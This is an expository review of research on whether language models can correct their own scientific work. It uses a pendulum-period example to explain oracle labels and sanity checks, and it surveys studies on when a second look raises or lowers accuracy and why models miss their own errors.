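# Can Language Models Correct Their Own Scientific Work, and What Does Passing a Check Show?

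## What self-correction, ground truth and a sanity check are

In research on language models, self-correction means that a model revises its own answer before anyone relies on it. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, which lets it answer questions, write code and draft papers. Its first attempt at a hard problem may be wrong, so researchers have tried having the model look for faults in its answer and try again. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, use the term for any method in which language models refine a model's answers while that model is in use, with or without outside tools.

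In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can recognise and repair its error did not give the right answer at the start. The usual reply is that spotting a mistake may be easier than avoiding one. How far we can leave a model to do science alone depends a good deal on whether that is true, and for which problems.

Models already do long stretches of scientific work. A research agent is a language model that plans, runs code, reads the output and writes up results over many steps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it chooses the next action within at least one stage of research, which excludes a model that a person prompts at every step. An agent may repeat the correction loop many times before a person sees anything.

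### The loop

The loop has four steps: produce an answer, check it, revise it, and decide whether to stop. Different information can enter at each step, as a small physics problem illustrates. Someone lifts the bob of a one-metre pendulum until the string is horizontal, then lets go. How long does the bob take to reach its lowest point?

The model answers using the question, any accompanying instructions, and whatever it retained from training. Suppose it uses the formula in almost every introductory textbook, T₀ = 2π√(L/g), where T₀ is the time of one full swing back and forth, L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A quarter of a full swing then takes 0.502 seconds. Kamoi and colleagues add the condition that the first answer should be the best the model can give with the information that the later steps will use. If the first prompt leaves out half the task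 and the second supplies it, the improvement comes from the better instructions.

The model then checks its work. It may simply reread it, which adds no new information, or it may get new information by running a program, searching the literature or receiving a measurement. In revision, the model uses the question, the first answer and the results of the check to write a new answer. Huang and colleagues used one prompt for each stage: answer the question, review the answer and write feedback, and answer again with the feedback in view. Some methods skip the written feedback and ask directly for a better version.

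The process then ends after a fixed number of rounds, or when the model judges its work good enough, a test passes, or a person who knows the solution stops it. The choice of stopping rule matters. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a loop in which a model writes safety-critical software and three verifiers report what is wrong with it. The verifiers are programs that compare software with a mathematical specification. All 15 runs with these reports ended in verified software. In a second experiment, the loop used only eight earlier checks, such as whether the code compiled, and stopped once they all passed. Every run in that experiment ended with software that at least one verifier rejected.

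### Ground truth, and where feedback comes from

Ground truth is the fact people judge an answer against, such as a measured value, a valid proof or a known solution. For the pendulum it is 0.592 seconds, which Morin (2007) gives in *Strategies for Solving Problems* for a numerical solution of the full equation of motion. The textbook formula assumes a small swing. *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, by Lima and Arun, puts the textbook formula's error above 0.1 percent for any release angle beyond 7° from the vertical, and at 15.3 percent for a release from the horizontal. So the model calculated 0.502 correctly, but from a formula that does not apply.

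An oracle label is the known correct answer, used to tell the model whether to keep revising. For example, a script might store the correct answer, 0.592, compare each of the model's answers with it, and ask for another attempt until the two match. The script never shows the model the stored number, but asking for another attempt reveals that an answer such as 0.502 is wrong. The script also stops at the first right answer, so the model can't go on to change it to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues point out that anyone who already has the answer has little reason to ask a model for it. Results from this setup show what a model could do with a perfect check on its answers, which a working scientist does not have.

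In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without new outside information. When asked to review its work, the model may recall that a release from 90° is not a small swing and switch to a better formula. It may also keep the wrong answer, 0.502, or abandon the correct one, 0.592, if it started there. The request to review contains nothing about pendulums, so any improvement has to come from knowledge the model already had but didn't use.

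External feedback is information that the model did not produce by judgment alone. Here the model could write a short program that simulates the pendulum in tiny time steps using its equation of motion, θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical and θ″ its angular acceleration. The program returns 0.592, which is new information for the model. But the feedback is only as good as the problem the model sets the program. If the model writes θ in place of sin θ, which is the small-swing assumption, the program returns 0.502 and confirms the mistake.

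Definitions differ on whether another trained model counts as an external source. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) includes other trained models among the external sources, along with tools, knowledge sources and evaluation metrics, and Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) do much the same in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* The narrower definition excludes them because a second model's assessment is still an opinion, and that model may share the first one's blind spots. A model used to assess another's work is called a judge model.

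### Sanity checks

A sanity check is a quick test that a correct result must pass but a wrong one may pass too. Physicists learn a standard set of them as students. Morin uses the term for a quick look at whether the size of a number is plausible. For example, if a calculation gives a car's skidding distance as a kilometre or a millimetre, it probably contains a mistake.

Checking units is the simplest case. The answer to the pendulum problem has to be a time, and √(L/g) is the only combination of the given quantities that comes out in seconds, so a formula containing √(g/L) or the mass of the bob must be wrong. According to teaching material from the University of Maryland, the check cannot catch a dropped factor of 2 or cos θ, because these have no units. It also cannot catch the misuse of T₀, because T₀ is itself a time.

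A stronger check is to take a quantity to a known limit, where the behaviour is already clear, and see whether the formula agrees. For example, any correct expression for the pendulum's period must decrease to T₀ as the swing becomes small.

Conservation laws can also serve as sanity checks, especially for simulations. Morin gives a program that computes the position of a mass on a spring after three seconds. With time steps of 0.01 seconds the program returns 1.965, and with steps of 0.0001 seconds it returns 1.823; the exact value is 1.822. Someone who didn't know the exact value could still have detected the error in the run with larger steps, because its energy grows by about 16 percent over the three seconds, when it should stay constant without friction.

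Programmers check code with unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code on inputs whose correct outputs the programmer already knows. A researcher can check a formula by plotting it against a simulation to see whether the curves match.

*CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark of condensed-matter physics problems, recommends building checks of units, conservation laws and limits into the way models generate answers. That seems sensible, as long as nobody takes passing the checks as proof that an answer is correct. Course notes from MIT (2017) define the unit and limit checks formally, work through an example that passes both, and conclude that passing proves only that the result is "not definitely wrong". The University of Maryland's *Units, limits, and symmetries* has students use these checks to eliminate impossible formulas from several candidates.

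### A wrong formula that passes

In 2002 Kidd and Fogg published a compact formula for the period T of a pendulum released from any angle θ₀:

T = T₀ / √cos(θ₀/2)

Suppose a model offers this formula as the exact law for a pendulum's period. The units are right, and the period does not depend on the mass or on whether the bob starts on the left or the right. For small swings the formula reduces to T₀, and its first correction to T₀ is the correct one, which Bernoulli found in 1749. The formula also gives an infinite period at 180°, as it should, because a pendulum on a rigid rod balanced exactly upright would never come down. For starting angles up to 90°, the formula's curve is barely distinguishable by eye from a simulation's.

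It is still an approximation. The exact ratios below come from the web page *simple pendulum*, and the second column follows from the formula.

| Release angle | Exact T/T₀ | Compact formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.017 | 1.017 | 0.01% |
| 60° | 1.073 | 1.075 | 0.13% |
| 90° | 1.180 | 1.189 | 0.75% |
| 120° | 1.373 | 1.414 | 3.0% |
| 150° | 1.762 | 1.966 | 11.5% |
| 165° | 2.185 | 2.768 | 26.7% |

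A pendulum on a string cannot swing properly from above the horizontal, so a researcher who works with strings might never test the large amplitudes where the formula is inaccurate. A researcher who replaces the string with a rod sees the errors at once. Gatland (2007), in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*, remarked that the formula is so simple that "it may not be recognized as an approximation". Kidd and Fogg knew it was an approximation, but a reader who has only the formula and a row of passed checks does not know this.

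The same gap exists in research that models assist. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using models for economic theory, notes that a checker's failure to refute a claim does not certify it. Its example is a numerical check run with a single random seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws. A claim may hold for those draws and fail for others. The false pass rate, which is how often wrong results get through, varies greatly between checks.

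### Scientific work by the signal available

Fields differ in how quickly and decisively researchers can learn, from the world or from a machine, that a result is wrong. The pendulum example has a version for almost every level of speed and decisiveness.

Formal mathematics has the strongest signal. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. It could certify that the equation of motion implies the exact formula for the period, but not that the equation describes the object on the string. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), which proposes extending machine checking to other sciences, acknowledges this limit. In its design, the researcher answers questions about how to model the data, and the machine checks everything after that.

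Computation with known outputs comes next. A program that calculates the period either reproduces the tabulated values or doesn't, so software developers can leave agents to work through a set of tests unattended. But the tests cover only the cases someone thought to include.

A simulation can produce values that no table lists, such as the period at 137.3°, but it provides a weaker check than a table does because it only computes what its equations imply. If the equations leave out air resistance, every result will too.

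Laboratory experiments include effects that the equations leave out, but they are slow and noisy. Lima and Arun timed a pendulum made from a 0.4-kilogram lead cylinder and one and a half metres of sewing thread, using a laser and a light sensor at the lowest point. They chose the heavy, narrow bob because air resistance had visibly distorted earlier measurements at angles above 35°. Delays are far worse in biomedicine. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate takes very little time or effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Experimental results also need interpreting. Ding and colleagues cite the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds, whose method of identifying its products later came under scrutiny.

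Open questions with no reference answer are at the far end. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, distinguish them from experiments that are merely expensive. A drug trial may take years, but everyone knows what would count as success. The value of a new concept, as entropy once was, may become clear only through later theories and instruments that depend on it, so no test available when the concept is introduced can measure that value. That leaves human or machine opinion, and *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) says that judge models cannot reliably establish that a scientific result is valid.

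This order ranks signals by speed and clarity rather than authority, since a careful measurement outweighs any simulation. Ding and colleagues use a finer scale of eight tiers, with formal verifiers at the top, executable tests and physical measurement just below, and model opinion at the bottom. Their audit suggests that agents seldom have access to the better signals. Of nine systems that ran a closed research loop, seven only re-ran their procedure mechanically and one had no external check behind its claim of success. The ninth validated its results against measurements inside the loop, but it predates language-model agents.

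### Understanding

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 39 models 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics. Twelve models scored above 95 percent, and one solved every problem. They also found cases in which the written reasoning did not support the final answer. These were rarer in more capable models but still occurred in strong ones.

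A modest sense of "understanding" is enough for judging scientific work. A model understands its result in this sense if it gives a correct reason for the result and can say where the result stops holding. A model meets both conditions if it derives T₀ from the small-swing assumption and adds that the formula fails for a release from the horizontal. A model that presents the Kidd–Fogg formula as an exact law meets neither, even if its numbers are accurate below 90°. Philosophers dispute whether conditions like these are sufficient for understanding.

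Three questions remain that require evidence to answer. Does revision make scientific answers more accurate when no ground truth is available to guide it? What does a passed check show about the result, the reason given for it, and untested conditions? How often does the process produce work that convinces readers but is wrong?

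## When a second look raises accuracy and when it lowers it

When a model revises its answers, it can keep a right answer, spoil a right answer, repair a wrong one, or still get a wrong one wrong. Only spoiling and repairing change accuracy. Many published results give only the accuracy before and after revision, so a small difference may mean that the model changed few answers, or that it spoiled about as many as it repaired.

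Whether a second look raises or lowers accuracy depends on two rates. The recovery rate, R, is the share of initially wrong answers that revision corrects. The harm rate, H, is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong.

### The break-even point

Write A for the initial accuracy and take N questions. The model starts with A × N right answers, and revision spoils A × N × H of them. It starts with (1 − A) × N wrong answers, and revision repairs (1 − A) × N × R of them. Subtracting the spoiled answers from the repaired ones and dividing by N gives:

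change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

This is bookkeeping, and it holds exactly for any set of questions on which someone has scored both answers.

Suppose revision corrects 30 percent of a model's wrong answers (the recovery rate, R) and spoils 2 percent of its right ones (the harm rate, H). A model that starts at 60 percent accuracy has 40 wrong answers in every hundred. Revision corrects 12 of those and spoils 1.2 of the 60 right ones, so accuracy rises to 70.8 percent. A model with the same rates that starts at 95 percent has only five wrong answers. Revision corrects 1.5 of those and spoils 1.9 of the 95 right ones, so accuracy falls to 94.6 percent. Revision raises accuracy when the starting accuracy is below R/(R + H), which here is 0.30/0.32, or 93.75 percent, and lowers it when the starting accuracy is above that.

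Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses the same condition as a multiplier. Revision raises accuracy only if the recovery rate is more than three times the harm rate when initial accuracy is 75 percent, and more than 19 times when it is 95 percent. At 95 percent, a model that makes more than one in 19 of its right answers wrong loses accuracy even if it corrects every mistake.

The two rates depend on the whole procedure, including the questions and the prompt, so they are not fixed traits of a model. Reitich had a small model, Llama 3.2, solve 500 arithmetic problems again after giving it the worked solutions of another small model, Mistral. Llama corrected 32 answers but changed 114 from right to wrong, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent. When the roles were swapped, Mistral corrected 263 answers and changed 10 from right to wrong, and its accuracy rose from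 34.6 to 85.2 percent.

### Repeating the loop

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend the arithmetic to many rounds. If R and H stay the same, accuracy after round t depends only on accuracy after the round before:

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ × (1 − H) + (1 − Aₜ₋₁) × R

The first term is the share of answers that were right and stayed right, and the second is the share that were wrong and got corrected. The rule leaves accuracy unchanged at the break-even point, R/(R + H). Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and that point by 1 − R − H, which is 0.68 with the rates above. Over three rounds, accuracy rises from 60 percent to 70.8, 78.1 and 83.1 for the first model, and falls from 95 percent to 94.6, 94.3 and 94.1 for the second. Both approach 93.75 percent, and the starting point affects only how many rounds they take to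 get close to it.

The derivation assumes that the model sees only the question and its latest answer in each round, so it doesn't hold for an agent that sees all its earlier attempts. The rule also treats the two rates as constant, but the questions still wrong after one round are probably harder, which should lower the recovery rate. Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round for eight models on eight datasets, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and found that the predictions were close to the results. Their revision step only asked the question again, and they add that the real process may be much more complex than the theory.

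Other experiments with many rounds of revision found both falling and rising accuracy. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), the average accuracy of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B over 16 runs fell gradually as it refined its answers. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes a critique before each revision. With this method, the model kept fixing wrong answers in later rounds, and few right answers turned wrong. Under the rule above, accuracy falls when a procedure starts above its break-even point and rises when it starts below.

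### With the answer key and without it

The dispute over self-correction took shape in 2023, when Huang and colleagues re-ran methods that had shown large gains. They tested GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic word problems) and CommonSenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), and GPT-4 on a random 200 questions from each. Each model could revise each answer up to twice. One condition used oracle labels (the known correct answers), while in the other the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

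| Model and questions | First answer | With oracle labels | One round without | Two rounds without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Random guessing would produce most of GPT-3.5's gain in the oracle column. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and the oracle label shows when the model's first choice is wrong. Guessing among the four remaining options would then find the right answer within two tries half the time. This would raise accuracy from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, compared with the 89.7 percent that GPT-3.5 reached.

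Without the labels, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions fell 37.7 points in one round. It must have changed at least half of its right answers to wrong ones, far too many to offset by correcting wrong answers at any plausible rate. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA are often somewhat relevant to the question, so a model that doubts its answer easily finds another.

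GPT-4's drop on GSM8K was smaller and less certain. Its correct answers fell from 191 to 183 in the first round. Reitich points out that these totals fit anything from eight right answers that became wrong and no wrong ones that were corrected, to 17 that became wrong and nine that were corrected. Chance is a plausible explanation for the **second** split but a poor one for the first. Either way, GPT-4 had little room to improve, because only nine of its answers were wrong at the start.

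Huang and colleagues also object to the first prompt used in one of the original tests of Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly critiques and rewrites its own output. The task was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback step had the model identify any that were missing. In a re-run with GPT-3.5, Self-Refine raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0 to 61.1 percent, using seven calls to the model. Huang and colleagues put the word "all" into the first prompt and got 81.8 percent from a single call. Applying the correction step to those texts lowered coverage to 75.1 percent.

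Self-Refine produced large gains on tasks such as writing dialogue and inventing acronyms, where quality is a matter of preference. Its original results on mathematics showed almost no gain. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1 percent and GPT-4 rose from 92.9 to 93.1. Gains were larger in a newer test in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), where four models using Self-Refine repaired 17.3 percent of their wrong answers and spoiled 4.5 percent of their right ones. Their accuracy rose 8.1 points because they started at only 42 percent, which left many wrong answers to repair. At the same rates, Self-Refine would lower any score that started above 79 percent.

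### How the request is worded

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that the 2023 result was due in large part to the prompt, which told the model to "find problems" with its answer and so implied that there were some. In their example, GPT-3.5 was asked where to find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose a field. When told to find problems, it replied that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to "tropical forest". When asked instead to verify whether its response was the most appropriate one, it kept its original answer.

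They compared three wordings on four models and six datasets, with the temperature set to zero to minimize randomness in how the models pick their words. GPT-4 Turbo's average accuracy across the datasets fell from 89.1 to 80.5 percent with a prompt to find problems, and to 86.7 percent with a prompt asking whether the answer was correct or incorrect. It rose to 89.7 percent with the neutral wording, which also raised the other three models' average accuracy.

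So the large losses are avoidable, at least for these models. But the average gains were only 0.6 to 1.1 points, and some individual gains were smaller. GPT-3.5 went from 75.92 to 76.00 percent on CommonSenseQA, which is one more correct answer out of 1,221 questions.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the extra room a second pass gives the model to reason in writing. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35 percent on CommonSenseQA when it first answered without explaining itself, and 75.92 percent after a review that set out reasons before giving a verdict. It also scored 75.92 percent in a single pass when the first prompt asked for its reasoning. This is evidence that a second look can help, but also that a better first prompt can achieve the same gain without one.

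Neutral wording doesn't always prevent a loss of accuracy either. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested five wordings of the review prompt with 11 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, holding the first answers fixed. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Prompts that pushed the model to switch increased the number of right answers made wrong more than the number of wrong answers made right.

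### Twenty-nine models

Zhang's main study is the broadest count of these transitions, with 82 pairings of a model with a task. It used 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and three tasks: BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. One round of revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 pairings on BoolQ, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

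Zhang gives full counts for six pairings. The break-even points below follow from those counts.

| Model and task | Start | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.6% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
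| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 88.6% | +7.3 |

Llama-3.1-70B was better at correcting its BoolQ mistakes than Olmo was, but it still lost accuracy because it started above its break-even point. Llama-3.1-8B changed nearly one in five of its right answers to wrong ones, yet gained 25.5 points because it started with only 230 right answers and had 1,089 wrong ones to correct.

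If revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, it may help to revise selectively. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to decide whether to ask for a second answer based only on the first, using inputs such as the model's confidence and whether the answer had the right format. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while using the gate raised it to 86.0 percent. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, but using the gate eliminated the whole gain. Training a gate also requires questions with known answers, so the method still needs ground truth, but at an earlier stage.

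Zhang acknowledges several limits. The study included no commercial frontier models and no harder modern benchmark. Prompts and scoring rules varied between pairings, and Zhang could recheck only two of the 82 against complete records of the individual answers. The gate results are exploratory. One of the rechecked pairings shows how much the rules matter. Olmo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, because the procedure kept each first answer unless its output explicitly requested a change, and it never did. In the other, a length limit cut off the reasoning behind about half of the first answers.

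### Gains that begin with a poor first score

The 25.5-point gain in Zhang's study started from a first-attempt score of 17.4 percent. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called CorrectBench to compare 11 correction methods. In that study the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.6 percent on the same dataset, GSM8K, at the first attempt. All four methods that used no outside source then lowered its score, by between 1.0 and 22.6 points. Applying Zhang's recovery and harm rates to a start of 81.6 percent also gives a loss, of about nine points.

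The two studies used different prompts and samples, so their rates would not match exactly, but something other than arithmetic ability probably kept the model's accuracy at 17.4 percent. For example, Zhang's scoring counts unreadable answers as wrong, and a second attempt can fix an answer's format without improving the reasoning. Liu and colleagues' results show a similar oddity. On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 began at 74.5 percent, below the 3-billion-parameter version's 85.2 percent, and then gained 14 points from revision.

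CorrectBench reports the most favourable results for self-correction on science questions, but the same doubt applies to them. On GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Self-Refine raised average accuracy across nine models from 18.6 to 40.7 percent. In Chain-of-Verification, a model writes questions that test its own answer, answers them separately and then revises. This method raised accuracy from the same starting point to 37.4 percent.

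GPQA's standard form offers four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. Six of the 11 models that Tie and colleagues list had first scores below that, and the lowest was 7.5 percent. Unless they posed the questions in some other form, the first prompt lost answers that the models could have given, and part of the 22-point gain comes from recovering them. The answer key also has at least one error. A printed example asks for the sum of the solutions of x² − 5x + 5 = 9. The model correctly answers 5, but the key has 3, so the benchmark marks the answer wrong.

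In their benchmark, Tie and colleagues sorted answers from different models into right and wrong and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise them using Chain-of-Verification. On GPQA, it corrected 31.6 percent of the wrong answers and made 8.1 percent of the right ones wrong. At those rates, revision breaks even when about 80 percent of the initial answers are right. It would raise accuracy for a model that gets a third or half of such questions right but lower it for one that gets nine in ten right.

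### Answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues tested whether the kind of task predicts how much a second look helps. They had five models revise their answers without outside help, and the clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability problems. These problems ask which true-or-false values for a formula's variables make the whole formula true. Finding the values can be extremely hard, but checking a proposed set only requires reading through the formula.

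Revision raised Mistral Large from 34.6 to 65.0 percent on these problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6 to 93.6, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97 to 100. Gemini's result shows that revision can still raise accuracy when the starting score is high. Gemini changed none of its right answers to wrong ones, so its harm rate was zero and its break-even point was 100 percent.

The pattern held within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a broader test of reasoning. Two judge models scored each sub-task for how easy its answers are to verify, and sub-tasks with higher scores tended to have larger average gains from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Sub-tasks rated as needing more reasoning also tended to gain more (0.54). Film recommendation scored low on both measures and gained little or nothing. Stav and colleagues call this analysis indicative because it relies on the opinions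 of judge models.

A model may simply replace its answer when nothing in the task shows that the answer is right. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score fell.

Scientific problems include some steps that are easy to check and others that are not. A model can check the solution to an equation by substitution, so it has a good chance of finding a slip on a second look. It can't check its choice of equation this way, so a model that rechecks the pendulum answer of 0.502 seconds may find nothing wrong with it.

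### Science questions and reasoning models

Few tests of unaided revision use science questions, and those that do use exam questions with answer keys rather than research problems. Besides GPQA, Liu and colleagues included a set of questions that mixes conceptual physics with formal logic. Their four main models gained between 0.6 and 1.4 points on this set with the neutral wording.

Stav and colleagues tested five models on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems in many subjects. All five improved on a second look, and DeepSeek V3.1 went from 13.5 to 20.0 percent correct. DeepSeek corrected wrong answers on 15 percent of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5 percent, which means it lost 63 percent of the answers it first had right. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 77 percent. A model with sound reasoning behind its right answers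 would not abandon most of them when asked to look again. These models were largely guessing again, with slightly better luck or slightly better reasoning the second time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the test, lost 27 percent of its right answers and gained 1.2 points overall.

There is also little evidence on reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They often check their work along the way, so a requested review may repeat checks they have already done. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test. It gave 34 models 1,000 problems, about a third of them in mathematics, from 11 fields and let each model revise for up to five turns. A judge model, GPT-4.1, marked every answer against a checklist of about ten criteria.

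Unaided revision barely changed the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3 percent and gained 1.8 points over the five turns, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. The break-even formula alone does not explain this, because models with scores that low have many wrong answers to repair. Their recovery rates must have been very small or their harm rates substantial. When Lee and colleagues told the models which criteria they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4 percent by the fifth turn. That feedback came from checklists based largely on reference answers, so it is close to an oracle label. Still, the result shows that the models could usually make a repair once they were told what was missing.

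Those models are now more than a year old. *AhaPro* (2026) tests newer ones, though on Chinese picture puzzles rather than science questions. It compares the first answer a model favours within a single chain of reasoning with the answer it finally gives. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong answers and changed 6 of 101 right answers to wrong ones, a gain of 8.4 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 3 of 99 wrong answers, not counting one correction to a near-identical phrase, and changed the same number of right answers to wrong ones.

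## Why models miss their own errors

A model can correct a wrong answer by detecting that something is wrong, locating the error and repairing it. With the pendulum answer of 0.502 seconds, that would mean doubting the number, tracing it to the small-swing formula and using a better formula. The recovery rate counts only the final result, so a low rate doesn't show which of these abilities is missing. A model can also reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without noticing that its first answer was wrong.

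### Finding an error and fixing it

The idea that models can fix errors but can't find them comes from Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of simple problem, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the five kinds, at least three people without special expertise looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly.

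Five models then tried the same task. An answer counted as correct only if it named the exact step with the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9 percent. Asking a model about each step separately, and having it reason about the step, made it much more likely to report mistakes in flawless solutions. Tyen and colleagues suspect that every extra question gives the model another chance to report a mistake that isn't there.

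To test repair, researchers told PaLM 2 where the first mistake in its own solution was. PaLM 2 rewrote that step and everything after it. For comparison, the researchers also had it restart from a randomly chosen step.

| Problem | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
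| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Supplying the error's location multiplied the number of repairs by 1.7 to 3.5, so finding the error was a bottleneck. But "can correct them" is generous, since PaLM 2 still left more than half of its wrong answers wrong on every kind of problem, even with the exact location. The repair method was deliberately crude, and the model could make a new mistake after the rewritten step. In much later work by Lee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 met nearly every criterion once it was told which ones it had missed, which suggests that stronger models are better at the repair itself.

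Error locations don't have to be perfectly accurate to be useful. Tyen and colleagues simulated error-finders of varying accuracy, and on most of the tasks the gains from correction exceeded the losses once the error-finder was right about 60 to 70 percent of the time. The small model they trained to find errors reached 38 percent accuracy at best.

Later work has found that reading a piece of reasoning is still an unreliable way to judge it. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) compares a detector of this kind with a method that turns the reasoning into a program and runs it on an altered question. On one type of failure, the detector flagged wrong reasoning less often than correct reasoning. The program's output matched the model's own answer to the altered question for 54.5 percent of correct solutions and 16.4 percent of wrong ones. A match was therefore decent evidence that the reasoning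 was sound, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong, because the model answered only 28.6 percent of the altered questions correctly.

### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 of the more complex arithmetic problems in GSM8K and kept the ones each model got wrong. To measure detection, Li asked each model whether its solution was correct. In a separate prompt, Li asked it to check every step and fix any errors. Li also had the models point to the step they thought contained the error, then try again with that hint. Li did not score whether they had pointed to the right step, so the experiment measured error location only through its effect on repair.

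| Model | First accuracy | Errors detected | Errors fixed | Fixed with own hint | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 | 26 of 168 | 114 of 168 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 | 19 of 148 | 90 of 148 |

DeepSeek, the strongest model, fixed only 17 percent of its errors, while GPT-3.5 fixed 27 percent and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 29 percent. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Arithmetic slips made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 percent of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's other errors came from misreading the problem or from faulty logic.

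This is plausible, since an arithmetic slip is easier to catch on a second look than a wrong choice of formula, but the data are too limited to support a strong conclusion. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and correcting three more would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The 95 percent confidence intervals for their correction rates overlap, at 6 to 35 percent for DeepSeek and 20 to 34 percent for GPT-3.5. The models also classified their own errors, which requires the ability being tested. Finally, a mistake in the answer key would look like a model error that resists correction, and such mistakes would make up a larger share of the apparent errors of a more accurate model.

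Li also concludes that detection and repair are largely independent, since GPT-3.5 detected 82 percent of its errors and fixed few, while Haiku detected 10 percent and fixed slightly more. GPT-3.5's detection score is hard to interpret because Li asked only about wrong solutions, so a model that labels every solution wrong would score 100 percent. Haiku's result is more informative. At least 28 of its 43 repairs were to solutions it had not flagged in the detection test, so it must often have fixed errors by solving the problem again.

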